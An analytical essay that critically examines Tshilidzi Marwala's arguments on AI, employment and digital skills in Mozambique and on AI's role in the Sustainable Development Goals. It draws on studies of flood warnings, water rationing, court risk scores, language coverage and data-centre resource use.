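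Much of this is sensible, but the list of safe skills is doubtful. Marwala names customer support and accounting as jobs that AI endangers, yet customer support depends on empathy and accounting on problem-solving. Coding is not safe either. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research by Demirci and others, who found that postings for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work. Mpedi and Marwala also hope that digital education will open up remote and gig work, with proper social protection, but AI has already cut demand for online freelancers, particularly writers and translators.

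A compulsory university course can't reach people who don't go to university. Participants at a workshop on Mozambique's digital skills, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, asked for more elementary training that would teach the whole population to use email, basic applications and the internet safely, with particular attention to women and rural youth.

### Do computers make people learn?

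Marwala cites a study from Nampula, a province in northern Mozambique, as evidence that digital skills matter. UNU-WIDER, his university's institute for development economics, conducted the study. Fewer than 15% of young people in Nampula regularly use computers, and those who do have significantly higher literacy and numeracy scores. He concludes that digital exposure "actively promotes learning".

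The finding, as he reports it, is a correlation and doesn't support that conclusion. Children from richer families are more likely both to have a computer and to attend a good school. Reading well also makes a computer easier to use, so reading skill may lead to computer use rather than result from it. ALIGN's *The more, the merrier?* reports that 44% of young men and 21% of young women in poor districts of Maputo and Beira frequently used a computer. Education, household wealth and city were among the main predictors of the gender gap in digital access there. The same factors could explain much of the difference in Nampula.

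Experiments with random assignment can separate the computer's effect from the family's. *Can technology improve the classroom experience in primary education?* reports one in Luanda, Angola's capital, where a programme brought learning software into ordinary primary classes. After a year, teachers missed fewer days and taught better, and pupils were more interested in learning. But test scores rose only in the subject that was most popular on the software. Computers can therefore help, but mainly with the subjects pupils use them to study.

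### Training where there are few jobs

Suppose that 1,000 young people apply for 200 office jobs, and a course doubles the chances of the 100 who take it. Of those trainees, 40 find work instead of 20. There are still only 200 jobs, so the 20 extra trainees have taken places that other applicants would have had. Total employment hasn't changed, even though the course looks like a success because only about 18% of the other applicants find work. Employment rises only if companies had vacancies they couldn't fill, if better workers let them expand, or if trainees start businesses of their own.

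Research from Marwala's university suggests that a shortage of jobs is a large part of Mozambique's problem. In a 2022 survey, the vast majority of manufacturers were doing very simple manual work that didn't appear to need science or engineering skills (UNU-WIDER, 2024). Information technology and transport together employed 1.4% of working Mozambicans that year. Training more science graduates would not by itself give the manufacturers a reason to hire them.

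Vocational training has not been a sure way into work either. Researchers surveyed 1,639 students at technical schools in late 2019 and telephoned them four times during 2020. UNU-WIDER (2023) describes the results as "weak employment outcomes overall". The pandemic was partly to blame, but Egger, Manhique and Tarp concluded that young people in Maputo and Beira, most of whom were unemployed throughout the crisis, were already in a dire situation before it. These findings don't show the effect of training itself, because that would require comparing the students with similar people who had none.

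Deliberately including women will take more than offering them places on courses. Bischler, Egger and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of gender gaps in youth employment in urban Mozambique*, followed people who were aged 15 to 25 in 2017. By 2020 the employment gap between young men and young women had grown by 10 percentage points. Only men seemed to benefit in the labour market from better education. If employers keep preferring men, or if women have to leave work to look after children, a coding course will do little to change that.

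Training inside a company at least begins with an employer who has work to offer. The ILO's *Empowering Mozambican youth through industry-based training* reports that ten technical graduates in Nampula started six-month paid internships at a factory that makes more than 25,000 egg trays a day from recycled paper. By then the initiative had reached 432 young people, about one for every 900 who enter the labour market in a year. The number of companies willing to take interns limits how fast it can grow.

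An economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told 360 Mozambique that the country must create about half a million jobs a year until 2030. Sub-Saharan Africa needs more than 15 million new jobs a year, and economic growth there creates few, according to the IMF (2025).

### Electricity before AI

Marwala doesn't claim that education is enough. He writes that AI will benefit Mozambique only with basic investment in energy, broadband and education. The UNU article ends with five priorities for African governments:

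1. Treat AI as strategic infrastructure and include it in national development plans.
2. Invest in skills, broadband and reliable energy, which are prerequisites.
3. Build the ability to use AI across government and education.
4. Make AI systems ethical and fair to all citizens.
5. Use AI in farming, energy, logistics and health.

Reliable electricity and affordable internet access should come first. A clinic can't use an AI system when the power is off, and training someone for online work is wasteful if she can't afford to go online. Onuoha, Donner and Brewster interviewed 332 young people in seven African countries and likewise found that AI skills are not enough without affordable access and resilient infrastructure. They also recommend teaching people to use AI in ways that raise their income. In Mozambique, where most people work for themselves, that is more suitable than preparing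 everyone for office jobs.

Marwala gives no costs for his priorities, but UNCTAD calculates that sub-Saharan Africa needs about $14.1 billion a year to connect everyone to broadband by 2030. In 2024 foreign companies announced projects worth $0.7 billion, or 5% of that. Local companies and governments also pay for networks, so the true gap is smaller, but foreign investors are unlikely to close it. Marwala seems to know this. In the interview *AI and the future of Africa* (Games, 2023), he said that technology companies invest where conditions are already developed. Initial funding for a poor province will therefore have to come mostly from the state or from aid and development banks, and a state that pays for power lines has less to spend on training.

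Marwala's warning about institutions is more precise than his remedy. Without stronger institutions and "more active labor markets", he writes, AI could reinforce enclave growth, in which foreign-led projects use a lot of capital and have few links to the local economy. For example, a graphite mine with self-driving trucks and a control room abroad would employ hardly anyone nearby, yet it would count as using AI in the real economy, his fifth priority. He asks for minerals to be processed locally, which would help, but none of the five priorities makes support for AI conditional on the number of jobs.

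## AI for the Sustainable Development Goals: water, courts and public rules

Marwala's five priorities for African governments were mainly things to build, but in a June 2026 keynote at the City College of New York, he argued that good technology would not be enough. "AI is a tool. It is not a policy," he wrote in the published version, United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on Its Own*. A program can predict or recommend, but people still have to decide who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for mistakes.

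Marwala says AI can forecast floods where river data are incomplete, model the spread of infectious diseases, help farms produce more, and predict commodity prices to support the energy transition. He says it can also bring legal and financial services to people who have had little access to them. In the United Nations podcast that year, he called zero hunger "a reasonable goal", with a big role for AI.

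### How far behind the goals are

Food insecurity affects 2.3 billion people, and the rate is well above its 2015 level, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages, The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). Of the 139 SDG targets with trend data, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN-backed research network, uses a stricter test, which excludes targets that are making progress but will miss the 2030 deadline. It projects that the world will meet only 16% of targets by then, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

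Lack of money is a large part of the problem. The United Nations puts the financing gap at $4 trillion a year, and official aid fell by a record 23% in 2025. About 2.1 billion people lack safely managed drinking water. AI can help a utility run its existing pipes, but new ones still need funding.

Marwala calls AI's abilities "genuine and increasingly well documented". The evidence supports this better for individual tools than for the goals as a whole. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies and found that 82% of the environmental ones portrayed AI's effects as positive. But most of the environmental studies looked at particular applications, such as smart electricity grids, and 92% of these were positive. Only 11% considered wider effects on behaviour and institutions,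 and just over half of those were positive.

The difference matters because a tool can make farming more water-efficient without reducing total water use. Suppose a program cuts the water a farm uses per hectare by 20%, and the farmer then irrigates 30% more land. Total water use rises by 4%, but a study that measured only water use per hectare would report a success.

Of the studies of human well-being, 44% were positive about AI's effects and 46% were negative. Researchers mostly expected AI to help health and incomes and to harm equality and employment. More than half of this work was conceptual, with arguments rather than measurements. Luna Carmeno and colleagues counted conclusions, which doesn't show how large any effect is, and their database searches stopped at the end of 2024.

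### Flood warnings that reach people

One of the better-measured deployments is in Bihar, a flood-prone Indian state. Google forecasts where rivers will flood and sends alerts to Android phones. Researchers worked with Google and a local relief organisation to set up a randomised trial in 319 panchayats, local governments that each cover two to five villages. Residents in both groups of panchayats could get the phone alerts, and in one group trained volunteers also passed the warnings on.

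In a survey of 634 households, those in the volunteer group received 2.37 more alerts on average during the 2022 flood season, an increase of 290%, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. That implies a rise from about 0.8 alerts to 3.2. These households were also 46.5% more likely to get an alert before the water arrived. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that those living away from the riverbanks were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood. IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes* reports that early results showed better physical health. J-PAL lists the longer-run results as forthcoming.

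This trial is strong evidence for Marwala's argument, though he doesn't cite it. Both groups had the same forecasts, so the gains came from the volunteers. In an earlier survey of flood-affected villages in Bihar, only about one in five people used a smartphone. Because both groups had the same forecasts, the trial can't show how much the AI forecast itself helps compared with an older forecast or none.

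In Nigeria, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's flood forecasts to decide when to send people cash. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that about 3,250 people in Kogi state received $105 each before the 2024 flood peaked. Floods reached all 53 communities the charity had selected. Food shortages affected 97% of recipients before the programme and 7% afterwards. However, the charity had no comparison group, and people also received a second payment of $210 to help them recover.

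Staff, not the forecast, decided who got paid. They chose to pay once 20% of a community's area was likely to flood, and they paid everyone eligible in the area. As a result, some better-off residents received money, while poor people who had already moved to higher ground did not. Enrolling by phone also risked missing the poorest. GiveDirectly acknowledges these trade-offs, and another charity could reasonably have made different ones.

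### Who goes short of water

Marwala's main example is a water utility. He says machine learning now predicts demand better than many older methods, which helps a utility waste less and withstand drought. The utility can also use these predictions to identify who should receive less water, but they don't show whether that outcome is acceptable.

In an invented town of 1,000 people, the 200 richer residents have gardens and use 250 litres of water a day each. The 800 poorer residents use 50 litres each, so the town normally needs 90,000 litres a day. A model correctly forecasts that drought will cut the supply to 60,000 litres a day.

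| Rule | Each richer resident | Each poorer resident |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 250 litres | 50 litres |
| Equal percentage cuts | 167 litres | 33 litres |
| Protected minimum of 50 litres | 100 litres | 50 litres |
| Customers who pay most come first | 250 litres | 12.5 litres |

All three rationing rules distribute exactly the 60,000 litres the model forecast. Equal cuts leave 800 people with 33 litres each a day, although they sound fair. The protected minimum cuts only the gardens' water. Putting the best-paying customers first may help the utility's finances.

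The choice of rule matters more here than a small improvement in the forecast. If the supply were 5% higher than predicted, equal cuts would leave poorer residents with 35 litres instead of 33, while the protected minimum gives them 50. A utility still needs some warning, or the reservoir may be empty before it can apply any rule.

Marwala is right that who sets the thresholds, who audits the results and who may object are questions outside the model, but judgements about fairness can still get into it. A model trained on past consumption learns how much water people used, which may be less than they needed. If the poorer residents used 50 litres because their taps ran dry every afternoon, the model treats a shortage as low demand. Software that rations water automatically also contains an allocation rule that a programmer had to write. Marwala came closer to this view in *We Keep Debating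 AI Law and AI Governance Separately* (2026), which appeared four days after the published address. He argued there that policymakers should treat engineering decisions as relevant to policy.

### Risk scores in court

Police and courts in several countries use risk scores to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. A score is explainable if people can see which facts raised or lowered it. Marwala argues that an explainable score can still be unjust, because the data behind it may be biased or incomplete.

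Suppose a program rates a man as high-risk because he has four previous arrests. That explanation is complete and correct. But if police patrol his neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, someone in the other neighbourhood who behaved the same way might have only two arrests and a lower score. The man's score partly reflects where police patrol, and the explanation doesn't show that.

Marwala wants people to have a meaningful opportunity to challenge such decisions, and independent institutions to check that the system stays within legal and ethical limits. Each would catch errors that the other misses. The defendant can show that one of the arrests was a case of mistaken identity, but he would need thousands of other people's records to show that the program overrates everyone from his neighbourhood. An auditor could examine those records but would probably never notice the one mistaken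 arrest.

At a conference on AI and law in July 2026, Marwala also asked whether courts should rely on probabilistic technology when the law demands proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to the University of Johannesburg's *Africa must shape its own AI future* (2026). That objection applies better to a program that identifies a suspect from video than to a risk score. Bail and parole decisions involve forecasts whoever makes them, and no judge can prove beyond reasonable doubt what a person will do next. A risk score's errors are better compared with those of a judge working without it. If the judge is more biased and harder to audit, a flawed score could be an improvement.

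Explanations still matter, because nobody can challenge a reason that the court won't give. According to the University of Johannesburg's *UJ leads national conversation on AI* (2026), South Africa's Deputy Chief Justice, Dunstan Mlambo, told the same conference that a court must be "intelligibly fair". Marwala accepts that transparency has a drawback, since people who know exactly how a system works may be able to manipulate it.

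### Technical standards and legal liability

In his New York address, Marwala identifies three gaps that threaten the SDGs. The first is between technical standards and legal responsibility. Engineers can agree on a safety standard for self-driving cars long before a legislature passes a law. If a car injures someone in the meantime, the standard doesn't establish whether the developer, the company that deployed the car, the hardware manufacturer or the operator must pay.

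Marwala is right that a standard can't assign liability by itself. But even without a new statute, courts can apply existing rules on negligence and defective products, and complying with a standard may help a company show that it took reasonable care. Proof is the harder problem, because an injured person may not be able to find out which company's decision caused the accident.

### Seven thousand languages

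A few countries and companies develop most AI, but it affects people everywhere. Marwala illustrates this gap by noting that only a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have meaningful representation in AI systems. Mpedi, his successor in Johannesburg, told the July conference that a legal aid tool isn't neutral if it can't reason competently in isiZulu or Sesotho.

Research broadly supports them. *Nsanku* (2026), a test of translation for Ghanaian languages, cites work by Robinson and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT did worse than conventional translation software in 84% of 204 languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on facts about the structure of languages. The models did best on widely used languages such as English, French and Mandarin, and worst on languages with little digital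 presence, such as Wichí and Kutenai.

The pattern is less simple among languages with more data. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages. The models were very accurate but fell short of humans in every language, and they did better in several Romance languages than in English. Newer models have overtaken some of those tested in these studies, so the gaps may now be smaller.

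Nobody can give an exact number of languages that AI serves well, because a model may recognise a language without translating it reliably. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) treats language support as several separate abilities. Even its broad collection covers only 203 languages, less than 3% of the world's 7,000.

### Electricity, water and land

The third gap is between digital growth and environmental sustainability. Marwala and five others wrote a United Nations University report on the subject that month. According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, the report estimates that the world's data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 945 by 2030, almost 3% of world electricity use.

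The release presents the 2030 figure as AI's power use. Marwala later describes it more carefully, attributing 945 terawatt-hours to data centres in general, which also store email and stream video, with AI driving much of the growth.

The release also compares the projected water footprint, 9.3 trillion litres, with the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. That works out at only about 20 litres per person per day. The total includes water used to generate electricity, so much of it would not have been tap water. Where the water is drawn matters more than the total. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres are drawing on water supplies during prolonged drought.

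Marwala calls AI's environmental footprint one of the least-discussed aspects of its expansion. That is doubtful for energy and carbon, which account for 72% of the environmental research that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed. It is much truer of water, which fewer than 5% of the studies addressed, and of land. Neglecting water and land can lead to bad decisions, because replacing coal with bioenergy can cut the carbon footprint of electricity by 70% on average but increase the water footprint more than thirtyfold and the land footprint a hundredfold.

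### Who pays, who acts and by when

In the New York address, Marwala asks governments to build institutions that can guide AI. He doesn't specify which ministry should act, what the work would cost or when it should be finished, even though the SDGs expire in 2030.

Marwala's most practical answer came earlier, in *AI: A Ladder To Progress Or A Trap Of Division?* (2025). He proposed that governments buy AI tools only from sellers that meet open standards and submit to impact assessments and rigorous stress tests. A water utility or justice department could put these conditions in its next contract without waiting for a treaty. The method is weaker where a government buys little or nothing, as with the flood alerts Google sends straight to people's phones. In the same article, Marwala calls for "targeted financing" and shared computing power for poorer countries but doesn't say who would pay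 for them.

Marwala's proposals for international rules are more specific about institutions than about money. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), he considers a single global regulator unlikely. He wants countries to recognise one another's safety certificates, based on standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, with political support from the UN and the G20. Developers would keep auditable records, which he calls "governance passports", of how they train and test their models. Recognising other countries' certificates would spare a small country the cost of testing every system itself, but it would also make that country depend on standards bodies in which, as he acknowledges, it may have little influence.

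He borrowed another idea from the rule that one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* (2026) proposes that developers disclose their systems' risks and suggest tests, and that the regulator choose the strictest test. Marwala thinks this would make honesty the developer's best strategy. But the rule works for cake because the second child can see both pieces. A regulator can't choose a test for a danger that the developer has hidden, and hidden information is the problem Marwala set out to solve. The proposal needs surprise inspections or heavy penalties for concealment.

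Marwala's article of 13 October 2026, *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, offers four principles: inclusion, adaptability, evidence and international coordination. In setting them out, he doesn't say who would pay or set a deadline. He also calls for remedies when systems fail and for poorer countries to develop their own AI infrastructure, both of which cost money.

The environmental report has led to a more specific request. On 23 June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew on its recommendations in calling on major AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to run all data centres on renewable power by 2030. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) describes this as a call for commitments, so companies can decline.

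### From the danger of delay to the need for rules

In *The Perils of Acting Too Slowly in Embracing Artificial Intelligence* (November 2023), Marwala worried that South Africa would adopt AI too late. "Lagging is not an option," he wrote. He set out eight steps, which covered education, AI for social good, collaboration, reskilling, the loss of skilled people, funding, data and computing power. He also asked for responsible use and ethical frameworks. But none of the eight steps would have helped someone challenge a wrong decision or established who was liable for it.

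By 2026 he was more worried about slow lawmaking. The subtitle of the New York address says that policy must "catch up first", although the text describes innovation and regulation as inseparable. In his July article, he asks policymakers to decide which trade-offs they accept before legislators draft the next law. That is sensible, but it adds a step to a process he already considers too slow. Guterres was more urgent that month, telling governments "Do not wait" at the launch of a UN scientific panel's first report on AI, according to UN News (2026).

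By 2023, 24 of the 38 doctoral students in AI whom Marwala had supervised in Johannesburg had left South Africa. Their departure makes the later programme look harder to carry out. An independent body that checks risk scores or water models would need people with that training, and it would have to compete with foreign technology companies to hire them.

Whether rules should come first depends on the use. If Bihar had waited for a complete AI law, its villages would have gone without the flood alerts. A family might lose a day's work to a false alarm, but a wrong risk score in court can keep someone in jail for months. Marwala's competition argument for rapid adoption doesn't apply to courts, since they have no foreign rivals. In 2025 he asked for human oversight of "high-stakes decisions", which suggests he would treat flood alerts and court risk scores differently, but he didn't say in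 the New York address where he would draw the line. Rules should come first for water rationing, as for courts, because most households can't switch to another supplier.
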